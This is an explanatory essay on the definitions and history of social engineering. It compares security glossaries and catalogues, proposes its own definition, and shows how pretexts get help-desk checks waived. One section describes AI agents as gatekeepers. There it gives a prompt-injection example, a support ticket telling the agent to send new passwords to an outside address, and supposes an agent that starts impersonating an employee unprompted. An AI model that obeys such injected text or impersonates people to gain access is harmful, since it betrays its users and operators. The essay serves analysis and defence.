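# What Counts as Social Engineering, and How It Differs from Deception, Manipulation and Paradox

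## Two meanings of the term and the security basics

In computer security, social engineering means getting people to give up information, access, money or approval that a rule protects, typically by pretending to be someone else or inventing a story. The standard example is a caller who persuades a company's help desk to reset the password on another person's account. Outside security, the phrase has an older meaning, the planned reshaping of a society, and in everyday speech people apply it to almost any influence they dislike. A report that someone "socially engineered" a person or an AI system may therefore mean that they got past a safeguard by lying, or only that they were persuasive.

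Specialists have not settled on a definition of social engineering. Wang, Zhu and Sun (2021), in *The Concept Evolution Analysis of Social Engineering*, complained that the concept had grown so vague and broad that it was starting to lose its meaning. Even one-line definitions differ. The Oxford English Dictionary entry given in GM Cyber Foundry's *Social Engineering; Hacking the Human* makes deception part of the meaning, while Rutgers University's course notes, *Social Engineering Attacks*, include any manipulation of people that compromises security.

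### The political meaning

The Dutch industrialist Jacques van Marken brought the older idea of social engineering into use in the 1890s. He ran a yeast and spirits factory in Delft, where he introduced accident insurance for his staff, schooling for workers' children and a form of profit sharing. In 1878 he set up the first works council in the Netherlands. *Jacob Cornelis (Jacques) van Marken*, a short biography from TU Delft, where he trained, credits him with founding the concept. He wanted the Delft school to produce social engineers, a new kind of graduate who would attend to the people in a factory as other engineers attended to the machines. *Jacques van Marken*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, dates his pamphlet on the subject to 1893, though other accounts give 1894.

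American usage has its own claimant. Carlson (2005), in *Social Engineering 1899-1999*, followed the phrase through a century of the New York Times and credited William Tolman, the secretary of a reform body called the League of Social Service, with coining it. In 1899 Tolman told the paper about a Boston department store that wanted someone to look after the needs of its employees, and he described the job as that of a social engineer. Since Van Marken's pamphlet came several years earlier, Tolman looks more like the person who established the term in America than like its inventor. (The paper's very first "social engineer", in 1887, arranged society events in a New York suburb.)

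The phrase soon spread beyond factories. Gehl and Lawson's *Masters of Crowds* describes three groups of Americans who adopted it in the early twentieth century. Social reformers surveyed poor neighbourhoods and ran classes to "Americanise" immigrants. Frederick Taylor had studied how factory workers moved and prescribed the most efficient way to do each job, and his followers applied the same thinking to managing workers generally. The founders of public relations came later and worked on the largest scale, through newspapers and radio. One of them, Edward Bernays, called the whole field "a broad social-engineering process". All three groups borrowed the prestige of the engineers who built bridges and sewers. They reasoned that experts should be able to use sociology and psychology to make a society work, much as engineers used physics to make a bridge stand.

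For some decades the phrase was mostly a compliment. Carlson found that President Roosevelt used it in 1934 to praise a settlement between carmakers and their workers, and that an American socialist used it in 1931 to praise the Soviet five-year plan. By the late 1940s it had also become an accusation, and an article in the same newspaper applied it to what Nazi and Communist rulers did to their subjects. The philosopher Karl Popper had meanwhile distinguished piecemeal from utopian social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He defended the piecemeal kind, in which reformers tackle one identifiable evil at a time, watch the results and correct mistakes. He thought the utopian kind, which rebuilds an entire society to a blueprint, led to tyranny. A reviewer of the American edition objected in 1951 that some social problems were too large for piecemeal treatment.

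Social engineering in this historical sense does not require lying. Van Marken's insurance scheme deceived nobody, and Roosevelt's settlement was a public agreement between parties who knew what they were signing. A government may use propaganda when it plans a city or integrates its schools, but critics who call such projects social engineering object to their ambition or to the planners' power. They rarely mean that someone got past a security check under a false name.

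### From telephone hackers to Kevin Mitnick

The security meaning developed among the phone phreaks, hobbyists who explored the American telephone network and found ways to make it do things its owner had not intended. AT&T ran that network as a regulated monopoly, and its staff held much of the knowledge of how it worked. According to Hackcurio, a website on hacker culture, operators and technicians were often easy to talk to on the phone. Many phreaks therefore called and posed as company employees. An RSA Conference review of Phil Lapsley's history of the phreaks identifies this practice with what people now call social engineering. The company was so large that technicians regularly took calls from colleagues they had never met, so a caller who used the right jargon sounded like another colleague.

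Susan Headley, who went by Susy Thunder, was among the best known of these callers. She worked in Los Angeles in the late 1970s and early 1980s, for a time alongside Kevin Mitnick. She called her speciality "psychological subversion", and her early practice had little to do with computers. Boing Boing's *Legendary psychosubversive hacker Susy Thunder decades later* (2022) quotes Claire L. Evans's profile of Headley on how she got backstage at concerts. She took the names of management companies from record sleeves. When a band came to town, she rang the venue as "Delilah from the P and Q Management agency" and asked for last-minute additions to the guest list. On the day, she collected her pass at the artists' entrance. If that failed, she carried a clipboard to look as if she had a job to do.

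The guest-list call has the same structure as the later computer cases. Someone at the venue could add names to a list meant for people the band or its managers had approved, and that person had a false belief about who was asking. The clipboard is also an example, even though it involves no spoken lie, because looking as if you have a role can mislead a doorman just as effectively as claiming it aloud.

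Not everything the phreaks did was social engineering. Hackcurio's *Trashing the Phone Company with Suzy Thunder* describes a 1982 report on ABC's programme 20/20 in which the young hackers explained that they found passwords in the bins behind the phone company's building. Reading a password off discarded paper is scavenging, since it deceives no one, though it may give a caller details that make a later story convincing.

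By 1995 Headley was using both names together, in a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON titled "Social Engineering and Psychological Subversion of Trusted Systems". Popular accounts, such as the Sapulpa Times' *What is social engineering?*, credit Mitnick with making the term widely known in the 1990s, when he was one of the most famous hackers in the world. Carlson dates the hacker sense to the 1980s and early 1990s, so Mitnick popularised an existing usage. It was still a minority usage. Carlson counted 736 articles containing "social engineer" or "social engineering" between 1899 and 1999, with a peak of 35 in 1996, after excluding what he called the few articles about hackers. A newspaper reader at the time would normally have met the phrase in its political sense. Robert Gehl, who later co-wrote a history of both traditions, told the interviewer Emma Briant that he had known it as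 a pejorative for government programs, "not as a fancy way of saying con artistry", until he came across it in hacker forums.

### Whether the two meanings share a core

In a 2018 history of the concept, Joseph Hatfield argues that the term's two meanings are related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". Hatfield follows the idea from nineteenth-century economic writing into the social sciences and then, using memoirs and interviews, into the hacker community of the 1960s to 1980s. On this account, both uses rest on the same three ideas. Epistemic asymmetry means that the engineer knows something the target does not. Technocratic dominance means that the engineer uses specialised knowledge to gain power over the target. Teleological replacement means that the target ends up serving the engineer's purposes instead of its own. Hatfield also claims that people who overlook the connection are worse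 at recognising and repelling attacks.

Gehl and Lawson reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In the University of Utah's *Professor Sean Lawson discusses his new book, "Social Engineering"*, Lawson defines the term broadly enough to cover both traditions, as manipulative communication meant to get a target to do things that benefit the social engineer and might not be in the target's best interest. In *Masspersonal Social Engineering and the Emergence of Individualized Information Warfare*, Lawson and Gehl list four practices that they find among both hackers and propagandists. "Trashing" is collecting data about the target, often from discarded sources. "Pretexting" is setting up a false role or front, which for a hacker may be a repairman's visit and for a propagandist a sham organisation. "Bullshitting" is mixing accurate information with deception and friendliness, and "penetrating"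 is getting into the minds, machines or public debates the engineer wants to affect. Communication scholars already used the word "masspersonal" for online communication that blurs the line between personal and mass communication. Lawson and Gehl use "masspersonal social engineering" for campaigns that aim personal, hacker-style approaches at whole populations, and their main example is Russia's interference in the 2016 American election.

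The two meanings share a style of influence, in which an expert steers people without their noticing. Headley used her knowledge of how venues handled guest lists to get an employee who meant to serve the band to serve her. Bernays studied what he called the group mind so that the public would come to want what his clients wanted. But a good advertising agency and much ordinary salesmanship work the same way, and this style of influence need not involve lying or getting around a rule.

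Those omissions matter in practice. Ivy Lee, another founder of public relations, advised companies to put so many good facts before the public that it would not magnify the bad ones. If all those facts are true, a sceptical reader can check every one and still come away with the impression Lee wanted. Headley's call to the venue would have failed if the person who answered had hung up and rung the real agency, but that check does nothing against a campaign of selected truths. Hatfield may well be right that attackers exploit an imbalance of knowledge, and knowing this could make staff warier, but the two problems need different defences.

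The same distinction applies to the events of 2016. Russian military intelligence sent members of Hillary Clinton's campaign emails that looked like security alerts from Google, and the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was among those who gave up a password in response. This was social engineering in the security sense, because the senders used a false identity to get into protected mailboxes. Russian operators also ran social media accounts under invented names and joined in political arguments. Those accounts deceived people about who was speaking, but a voter who reads a post and changes their mind has not released anything that a security rule protects. Lawson and Gehl have good reason to study the two activities together, since the same Russian operation used both and the stolen emails became part of the public argument. But anyone deciding whether someone got through a safeguard,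 and how, has to consider the two activities separately.

### Authentication, authorisation and the gatekeeper

Suppose an accountant forgets a password and calls the help desk, where a clerk can set a new one. Company rules let the clerk do this only for the account's owner, so the clerk asks for something the owner should know or have, such as an employee number or a code the company has just sent to the owner's phone. This step is called authentication, which means checking that someone is who they claim to be. Authorisation means deciding what an identified person or program may do. For example, the accountant may be allowed to open the ledgers but not the payroll files.

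The clerk in this story is a gatekeeper, a person or system that can release information, grant access, pay or approve something that a rule protects. Many gatekeepers are less obvious than a guard at a door, such as a junior employee who can change a supplier's bank details or a program that pays invoices.

An outsider might ring, give the accountant's name and recite an employee number found on an old payslip. If the clerk accepts this, authentication has failed. Authorisation then works as the company intended, but it lets the outsider open everything that the accountant can. A lie can also target authorisation directly. The real accountant might ring, identify herself truthfully, and falsely say that the finance director has approved her access to the payroll files. In either call, the pretext is the invented situation that makes the request look legitimate.

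In both calls, something false leads the clerk to use a power the clerk really has. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the password software doesn't need the clerk, and security staff would ordinarily call that a technical attack. The case is harder to classify if the clerk resets passwords for anyone who calls, without asking questions. The outsider may still have given a false name, but the name made no difference to the result, so it is doubtful that the lie was how the outsider got in.

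### AI systems as targets and as deceivers

Companies can also put an AI model in the clerk's place. An AI agent is a language model that not only produces text but also takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing accounts, so an agent on a help desk could reset the password itself. That makes it a gatekeeper in the sense that it can grant access, whether or not it understands or believes anything.

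Writers sometimes use "social engineering" interchangeably with two terms for attacks on such systems, "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI model reads, to make it act against the wishes of its user or its operator (the business that deploys it). For example, an attacker might file a support ticket containing an instruction to send every new password to an outside address. The attack is possible because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the ticket as text, and it may follow the instruction in the ticket instead of only processing it. A jailbreak is input, usually typed by the user, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

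Both words can apply whether or not anyone used a false story. The line in the support ticket could be a bare command, or it could also falsely claim that the security department has approved the transfer. A jailbreak may be a user's false claim to be a doctor, or a string of characters that is meaningless to a human reader. Someone who reads that a model was "jailbroken" therefore learns what the model ended up doing, but much less about how the attacker got it to do so.

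Claims that connect AI with social engineering come in two kinds. In the first, the AI system is the target. For example, the outsider tells an AI help-desk agent that he is the accountant, and the agent resets the password. To assess such a claim, one needs to know what the agent had the power to do, what false information it received, and whether it would have acted the same way without that information. In the second, the AI system is the deceiver. For example, an AI agent calls a human clerk, gives the accountant's name and asks for the reset. The same questions then apply to the clerk, but one also needs to know whether a person instructed the agent to pose as the accountant or whether it began doing so while pursuing another task. A single call can raise both kinds of claim if one AI agent calls a help desk and another answers.

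## What the published definitions require

Published definitions of social engineering differ on whom the attacker must target, which methods count, what the attacker must be seeking, and whether the attacker must intend harm. They differ most on methods. Some require deception while others accept any kind of influence, so bribing a clerk is social engineering under some definitions but not others.

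### Glossaries and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an online glossary of definitions from government security publications, including several for *social engineering*. The shortest comes from a guide to security testing and covers attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. A close variant adds that an attacker could use the information against systems or networks. Both definitions include failed attempts, but they are too narrow because they limit the result to information. An attacker can also trick someone into acting without revealing anything, as when an accounts clerk pays a fake supplier's invoice or a help-desk clerk sets a new password that the caller picked.

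A longer entry, used in NIST's digital identity guidelines, adds unauthorised access and fraud to the possible results. On a literal reading, the deceived person obtains the access or commits the fraud, though the intended meaning is presumably that the deceiver does. The entry is also narrower about means, if its wording is taken seriously, because it specifies that the deception works "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". That description fits a months-long romance scam better than a two-minute phone call or a single email.

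The international network security standard ISO/IEC 27033-3 defines social engineering without mentioning deception. SNIA's *social engineering*, an entry in a storage industry association's dictionary, quotes the standard's 2010 wording as the "act of manipulating people into performing actions or divulging confidential information". This covers the payment and the password reset, but it doesn't mention an attacker, a broken rule or bad intent. Whether an act counts depends on the meaning of "manipulating", which philosophers dispute. The examples SNIA adds are all tricks, such as getting people to open a malicious file that looks harmless.

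Other official definitions vary just as much. *Social Engineering*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes an attacker who exploits the "human factor" for criminal purposes. The Open Risk Manual's wiki entry *Social Engineering*, adapted from material by a council of US bank regulators, first describes social engineering as trying to deceive people. Its examples include blackmail and threats, although a blackmailer who really has compromising photographs need not deceive anyone.

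In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, written for people who draft internet standards, Shirey (2007) called "social engineering" a euphemism and told authors to stop using it because it was "too vague". They should instead name the actual means, such as bribery, coercion, impersonation or lying. This is good advice for describing a single incident, since "the caller posed as a technician" is more informative than "the caller used social engineering". But almost two decades later, people still use the term in standards, catalogues and news reports, so readers need a way to decide what a claim that uses it means.

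### Scholars and practitioners

*Towards an Ontological Model Defining the Social Engineering Domain* (Mouton, Leenen and colleagues, 2014) lists fifteen definitions from earlier work. According to the paper, the only element common to all of them is that someone exploits a human being to gain unauthorised information or to get some action performed. Only five mention deception, tricks or disguises. The earliest usage it identifies, from 1987, is much more specific and describes attempts to exploit help desks and similar support services.

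Their own definition is "using social interaction as a means to persuade an individual or an organisation" to comply with an attacker's specific request. The interaction, the persuasion or the request must involve a computer-related entity. The definition does not require a lie, so it is broad about means, but the computer condition excludes some obvious cases. Übelacker (2023) objected to this condition in a Hamburg doctoral thesis, *Investigations into Social Engineering Evidence for Security Research*, using the example of the grandparent scam, in which a fraudster asks an elderly person for cash to help a relative in trouble. The fraudster may telephone or come to the front door, and it would be odd if only the telephone version counted.

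Mouton and colleagues usefully distinguish three forms of communication. An attacker may hold a two-way conversation, send a message without expecting a reply, or leave something for the target to find. Their example of the last is an infected flash drive placed where an employee will pick it up. The attacker and the employee have no direct contact, but the attacker has still arranged for the employee to receive something misleading.

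Wang, Sun and Zhu proposed a definition in 2020 that emphasizes the result. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) restates it as requiring the attacker to "exploit human vulnerability through social interaction to breach cyberspace security". Deception is one of several permitted means, along with influence, persuasion, manipulation and inducement. Ordinary salesmanship does not qualify, because the attacker must aim to breach security. But "human vulnerability" can be read broadly. The terms that Wang and colleagues collected from the literature include greed as well as kindness and carelessness, and greed is presumably what makes someone vulnerable to a bribe.

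Übelacker's definition is the strictest of those compared here. It has five conditions: a person's action or reaction enables the attack, the attacker intentionally starts the communication, the person is unaware of the attacker's true intentions, the attacker means to harm someone, and the attacker uses a deceptive technique. The unawareness condition excludes bribery, blackmail and coercion, since someone who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat knows what is going on. The first condition excludes searching through rubbish, because nobody has to be persuaded of anything. Übelacker scored ten published definitions against the five conditions and found none that stated all of them explicitly. NIST's longer entry came close, leaving only the attacker's intentional communication implicit.

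The condition about harm is the least convincing of the five. Companies hire testers to ring their help desks under false names and find out whether the staff will reset a password. A tester tells the same lie as a criminal, and the clerk makes the same mistake, but the tester wants to help the company. Übelacker deals with this by treating researchers as people who imitate malicious intent. It seems simpler to leave malice out of the definition and judge separately whether an act of social engineering was wrong.

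Many practitioners use a far broader definition. *Social Engineering Defined*, on the website of the security consultant Christopher Hadnagy, covers "any act that influences a person to take an action", whether or not the action is in that person's best interest. This definition excludes almost nothing, because every action either is or is not in someone's best interest. Under it, a doctor who persuades a patient to take prescribed tablets has socially engineered the patient, and so has a friend who recommends a film. The page itself counts doctors, salespersons, parents and children as social engineers, on the grounds that benign and malicious influence work by the same principles. That may be true of the psychology, and a trainer who teaches people to notice influence has reason to stress it. *Social engineering, SE*, course material from Tampere University in Finland, similarly defines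 social engineering as influencing a target person so that a goal is achieved, but its examples of goals, gathering information and gaining access, are more closely tied to security.

### Catalogues of incidents and attacks

Compilers of catalogues, unlike those of glossaries, need a category for every incident or technique, and they tend to group together everything that works through people. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, classifies incidents with a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which has seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. The "social" kind covers influencing human behaviour, and its varieties include bribery and extortion as well as phishing and pretexting. According to Verizon's *social engineering*, every incident that the company files under that heading involves a social action.

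This breadth affects what people conclude from the reports. An insurance trade article, IRMI's *Hacking, Malware, and Social Engineering*, used older breach data to call solicitation and bribery the most common social engineering tactic. Verizon's *Social Engineering* (2024) attributed a large rise in extortion within the category to the MOVEit incident, in which criminals stole data through a flaw in file-transfer software and threatened to publish it. The thieves really had the data, so their victims faced a real and unpleasant choice that checking the sender's identity more carefully would not have changed.

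Even the narrower terms vary between catalogues. The VERIS wording reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines pretexting as a dialogue that is built on an invented scenario and, unlike phishing, does not transfer data from the victim. MITRE's entry *Pretexting* also requires an invented scenario but includes getting the victim to release information. A caller who invents a story to obtain a password is therefore phishing under the VERIS definition and pretexting under MITRE's.

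MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains two such catalogues. The older one, CAPEC, describes patterns of attack. Its category page, MITRE's *Social Engineering*, refers to manipulating and exploiting people and adds that the term typically applies to trickery or deception. But one of the patterns in the category, MITRE's *Manipulate Human Behavior*, states, "Many interpersonal social engineering techniques do not involve outright deception". Its subtypes include influence through incentives, which seems to cover bribery. The category also includes parameter injection, an attack on a program's input, where there may be no person to influence.

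The other catalogue, ATT&CK, describes the behaviour of attackers in real intrusions. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry added in April 2026, covers influencing users to take actions that result in unauthorised access, the approval of changes, the disclosure of sensitive information or the running of an attacker's instructions. The entry does not require deception, and it mentions scare tactics, meaning threats of repercussions for people who do not comply. Yet both specific techniques listed under it, impersonation and email spoofing, are deceptive. The impersonation entry describes attackers who pose as an executive, a colleague or a supplier to "persuade and trick" the target.

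In the ATT&CK entry's examples, the attacker gets users to take actions they have the authority to take, such as resetting a password or approving a payment, instead of bypassing access controls. Most of the glossaries lack this idea.

| Definition | Target | Means | Result | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, short entries | Someone | Trickery | Information | Implied by "trick" |
| NIST, longer entry | An individual | Deception, by gaining trust | Sensitive information, unauthorised access or fraud | Implied by "deceiving" |
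| ISO/IEC 27033-3, quoted by SNIA | People | Manipulation | Any action, or confidential information | Not stated |
| Mouton and colleagues | A person or organisation | Persuasion through social interaction | Compliance with a request, with a computer involved somewhere | An "attacker" makes the request |
| Wang, Sun and Zhu, restated by Wang and colleagues | A person | Exploiting a human vulnerability through social interaction | A breach of cyberspace security | An "attacker" aims at the breach |
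| Übelacker | A person unaware of the attacker's intentions | Deception | Anything the attacker values | Harm |
| *Social Engineering Defined* | A person | Any influence | Any action | None needed |
| VERIS, as used by Verizon | People | Influence, including bribery and extortion | An effect on an organisation's assets | Not stated for the category |
| CAPEC, from MITRE | A person or group | Manipulation, with or without deception | Information or actions that serve the adversary | An "adversary" acts |
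| ATT&CK, from MITRE | Users | Influence, including threats | Unauthorised access, approvals, disclosure or running instructions | An "adversary" acts |

### Four cases

Four simple cases help show the differences. In the fake IT call, a stranger rings an employee, claims to be from technical support and asks for the employee's password. MITRE calls this kind of telephone pretexting the most common social engineering attack. In the bribe, a stranger who is openly an outsider pays a help-desk clerk to reset the password on someone else's account. In the sales pitch, a manager who is allowed to buy software does so after the seller describes it truthfully. In the door case, a stranger walks into an office behind an employee who has just opened the door with a pass.

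| Definition | Fake IT call | Bribe to a clerk | Honest sales pitch | Following through a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, short entries | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST, longer entry | Yes, if one call can gain "trust" | No | No | Only if the stranger deceives the employee |
| ISO/IEC 27033-3, quoted by SNIA | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Only if the stranger manipulates the employee |
| Mouton and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if paying is persuading | Only if the seller is an "attacker" | Only if the stranger asks to come in and a computer is involved |
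| Wang, Sun and Zhu, restated by Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if greed is a vulnerability | No | Only with some interaction and a cyberspace target |
| Übelacker | Yes | No | No | Only if the stranger deceives the employee |
| *Social Engineering Defined* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the stranger influences the employee |
| VERIS, as used by Verizon | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the stranger influences the employee |
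| CAPEC, from MITRE | Yes | Yes, as an incentive | No | Only if the stranger manipulates the employee |
| ATT&CK, from MITRE | Yes | Yes, on its wording | No | Hardly, since the entry concerns computer platforms |

All the definitions count the fake IT call as social engineering, so agreement on that example shows little about what someone means by the term. The practitioners' definition is too wide because it also covers the sales pitch. Several of the others exclude the honest seller only because they contain the word "attacker" or "adversary", which leaves open what makes someone an attacker.

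The published definitions split about evenly on whether bribery counts as social engineering. A clerk who takes a bribe knows that the stranger has no right to the account, while an employee fooled by a fake call does not know that the caller is a fraud. Using one name for both hides the fact that they need different defenses. Giving staff a better way to check who is calling would stop the fake call but not the bribe, which a company has to prevent by thinking about pay, loyalty and supervision.

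The answer in the door case depends on what the employee saw and thought, which the usual description leaves out. Security people call the case tailgating, and *Defining and Fortifying Against Cognitive Vulnerabilities in Social Engineering*, the summary of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, lists it as a physical form of social engineering. But if the stranger catches the door after the employee has walked on, nobody has made a decision about the stranger. If the employee holds the door because the stranger wears a courier's jacket and carries a stack of boxes, the employee has acted on a false appearance. If the employee holds the door out of politeness and would do so for anyone, the stranger's clothes make no difference.

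### A working definition

None of the published definitions covers the fake call, excludes the bribe and the pitch, distinguishes the versions of the door case, and also applies to a software gatekeeper. This reference therefore proposes its own definition, which is not an established standard. Social engineering is getting a gatekeeper to use its own power for someone not entitled to it, by communicating something false on which its decision depends. If the gatekeeper refuses, the act is attempted social engineering.

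One of the definition's four conditions is a gatekeeper, a person or system with real authority to grant the request, as in ATT&CK's examples. This condition excludes the phreaks' searches through rubbish bins and the persuasion of voters. Most of the published definitions mention only people as targets. Including systems allows the gatekeeper to be a program that approves requests, but it does not mean that every way of fooling a program counts as social engineering.

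Someone must also communicate with the gatekeeper, though not necessarily in speech. A uniform, a courier's jacket or a flash drive with a misleading label can be enough. A stranger who slips through a closing door behind an employee's back doesn't meet this requirement, because the stranger has communicated nothing to the employee.

The stranger must communicate a falsehood on which the gatekeeper's decision depends. Usually this is a false claim to an identity or approval that the rule requires, but it can also be something the rule does not mention, such as an invented emergency that moves a clerk to make an exception. This condition excludes openly paid bribes and honest pitches. A briber who promises money and never intends to pay is an awkward case. The clerk has relied on a falsehood, so the act fits the wording of the definition, even though the clerk never thought the request was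 legitimate. The definition is probably a little too wide here, and it would be clearer to describe the case as a bribe with a false promise.

The fourth condition is that the gatekeeper makes the grant because they accept the false fact, or that the other party seeks a grant on that basis. This condition also makes intent relevant. A hired tester who invents the finance director's approval to get access is using a falsehood to get in, while an accountant who mistakenly believes the director has approved the access is not. Including the tester in the definition doesn't imply that the test is wrong.

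Übelacker's historical example meets all the conditions. In 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on the uniform of a Prussian Guards officer, told soldiers that he was acting for the Emperor and had them arrest the mayor and treasurer of Köpenick on suspicion of false bookkeeping. He left with about 3,500 marks from the town's treasury. The soldiers had the power to make arrests on an officer's orders, and they obeyed Voigt because his uniform led them to believe, falsely, that he was an officer. Voigt used no computer and was not after information, so neither the definition by Mouton and colleagues nor NIST's short entries cover the case. The arrested officials are harder to classify, because they may have complied out of fear as well as belief.

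People who hand over their own savings, as in the grandparent scam, are also borderline cases, because no employer has told them whom they may pay. The grandmother can be seen as a gatekeeper who keeps the money for her family, with the caller falsely claiming to qualify for it. Someone who finds this reading strained can call the scam fraud instead, and the difference matters little.

### The case for a broader definition

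The strongest argument against requiring a false fact comes from the people who defend organisations. CAPEC's entry on manipulating behaviour describes an adversary who puts the target at ease until information slips out. For example, a stranger at a conference might start a friendly conversation with an engineer, planning to learn a secret about a new product. The stranger gives their real name and employer, asks good questions, listens well, and knows the launch date by the end of the evening. The company's security staff would want this in their training, largely regardless of whether the stranger had lied.

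Detection works similarly. For ATT&CK's new entry, MITRE suggests looking for password resets, role changes and approvals that come shortly after a message or a call to the help desk, especially outside normal hours. These signs look the same in a log whether the attacker lied, flattered or threatened. A broad category therefore suits anyone who has to spot harmful requests before knowing which method the attacker used, and it also fits established usage.

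The narrower definition is better for explaining how someone got through a particular safeguard. MITRE's recommended countermeasures include an extra verification step for the kinds of resets and approvals that impersonators often seek. That step does nothing about the friendly stranger at the conference, who gives a real name, or about a clerk who has taken money. An organisation can reasonably cover all of these in one training course and still need separate words for them after an incident. The drawback of the narrower definition is that some attacks in the security literature need another name, such as elicitation for the conversation at the conference.

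### The counterfactual test

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because a lie can accompany a request without being the reason it succeeds. Under the counterfactual test, a falsehood was not the means if the gatekeeper would have granted the request without it. For example, if an employee holds the door for everyone, a stranger wearing a courier's jacket would have got in without it, so the jacket was not the means.

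The closest published equivalent to the counterfactual test is Übelacker's requirement that the target's reaction be the "key enabler" of the attack. That requirement covers whether the attack depended on the person. The counterfactual test applies one step earlier, to whether the person would have reacted the same way without the lie.

Applying the test requires deciding what "without the false fact" means. Consider again the clerk who resets passwords for anyone who calls, and an outsider who claims to be the accountant. If the outsider makes the same request without the claim, the clerk still grants it. If the outsider instead admits that the account belongs to someone else, even this clerk would probably refuse. The first comparison is the right one for testing whether the claim affected the clerk's decision. The second requires a confession that no attacker would make, and under it almost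 any secret would count as a decisive lie.

The test has a more serious weakness when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose the clerk will reset the accountant's password for the accountant herself or for anyone acting for the finance director. An outsider claims to be the accountant and adds that the director has asked for the reset. Either lie alone would have been enough, so neither makes a difference when tested separately, even though the outsider got in by lying. Removing all the false claims at once fixes this version of the problem, because the clerk then has no reason to reset the password.

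That repair fails if one of the sufficient causes is not a lie. Suppose the clerk finds the accountant's name on the staff list and resets the password, but is so eager to please that a few minutes of pleading would also have been enough. Without any falsehood, the outsider would still have got in by pleading, yet the clerk in fact relied on the name. It is better to ask which reason the clerk acted on, and the search of the staff list is good evidence of that. One way to make this precise is to ask whether the false fact was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were actually at work and were together sufficient for the grant. The name, the staff list and the clerk's use of it form such a set, while the pleading belongs to none because it never happened.

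The case is different if the outsider has paid the clerk in advance. The outsider still gives the accountant's name so that the recording of the call will sound normal, and the clerk goes through the motions of looking it up. The clerk types the false name into the system but does not believe it and is not applying the rule. The lie may deceive whoever later listens to the recording, but it does not deceive the gatekeeper, who makes the reset because of the bribe.

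Sometimes a clerk acts for two reasons at once, such as believing a caller's false name and wanting to do a pleasant caller a favour, and either would have been enough. The lie was then sufficient but not necessary, and there may be no fact about which reason was the real cause.

When the gatekeeper is a program, investigators can test whether the false claim made a difference by sending the same request again without it. If the program is a language model, they should repeat the test many times, because its answers to identical requests can vary. They can't run this test directly on a human clerk, so they have to infer the answer from recordings, the rules the clerk was supposed to follow and how the clerk treated other callers.

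## How a false story gets a security check waived

In the central case of social engineering, an outsider calls a company's help desk, poses as an employee and gets a new password for that employee's account. *The Shadow of Fraud* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides such attacks into four steps: gathering information, building a relationship, exploiting it and carrying out the attack. A help-desk call may last only a few minutes, which leaves little time to build a relationship, so the outsider does most of the work before the call.

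### Preparing the story

The outsider has to learn enough about the employee to pass for them, and enough about the company to know whom to ask. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu, 2022) describes three ways to do this: watching the people and the place, searching the rubbish, and reading public information, now mostly on websites and social media.

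Much of this research concerns someone who won't be on the call. *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (Rogers, Crompton and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the target, whom the attacker talks to, from the victim, who suffers the fraud afterwards. If the outsider calls a clerk and poses as an accountant, the clerk is the target, and the accountant and her employer are the victims. The clerk has to judge the call without knowing how many facts about the accountant are already circulating.

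An attacker can also guess details that their research doesn't turn up. Rogers and colleagues are mainly interested in how much a table of statistics reveals about individuals, and they start from the observation that guessing works best when a distribution is very uneven. For instance, if nearly everyone in a small branch office reports to the same manager, an outsider who knows only that the accountant works there can name her manager with some confidence. Rogers and colleagues expect fraudsters to reason by analogy, from a general understanding of people and their circumstances, rather than do the mathematics.

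Next the outsider chooses an identity. Impersonation creates a false belief about who is asking. Someone who wants the accountant's password has few options, because the rules allow a reset only for her or perhaps someone acting on her behalf. Someone trying to enter a building has more. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues contrast authority figures, such as a manager or an IT auditor, with ordinary ones, such as a cleaner or a delivery driver. Staff may help the auditor because they fear the consequences of refusing, while the driver blends in.

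The outsider also needs a reason for calling. Pretexting creates a false belief about the situation that makes the request look proper. For example, the story might be that the accountant is travelling and has a new phone that the company's system does not recognise. Pretexting often involves impersonation as well, as when investigators working for Hewlett-Packard obtained phone records by posing as board members and journalists. It can also happen without impersonation, as when the real accountant falsely claims that the finance director has approved the request.

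A fabricated story can also create a false belief unrelated to the rule. If a caller says her child is in hospital, the clerk believes there is an emergency and may hurry or skip a step out of sympathy.

Phishing creates a false belief about where a message or web page comes from. Someone receives an email that seems to be from their bank, follows the link and types their password into a page they take to be the bank's. The recipient is the gatekeeper, since they hold the password. Security writers call the telephone version vishing. A vishing call in which the caller claims to be from the bank is also an impersonation, so different reports can list the same call as vishing or impersonation.

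In one variant, the victim contacts the attacker. The attacker causes a fault on an employee's computer and provides a number to call for help, for example by leaving a business card or putting the number in the error message. The employee calls, falsely believing that the fault was an accident and that the helper had nothing to do with it. A company rule about checking callers' identities doesn't protect against this, because the employee made the call.

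### The request and the exception

The request itself can be ordinary. Help-desk clerks reset passwords all day, so one more reset does not look suspicious. But the caller has to pass a security check first. If the company sends a code to the accountant's phone, an outsider posing as the accountant cannot read it out. The outsider therefore has to explain why they cannot pass the check, usually with a familiar office problem such as a lost phone, a locked account or a payment that has to go out within the hour.

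Companies allow exceptions because their checks also stop honest people. Employees lose phones and forget passwords, and without an exception they couldn't work until someone saw them in person. Some payments really are urgent. So companies write a second procedure for people who cannot complete the usual check, or leave the clerk to improvise one.

This second procedure is nearly always weaker because it exists for people who lack the usual proof. The clerk has to tell an employee without a phone from an impostor without one, and the remaining evidence is mostly what the caller knows. An impostor can also choose this procedure by claiming to have lost the phone. A company may spend a great deal on its ordinary check and gain little from it if the exception is easy to get.

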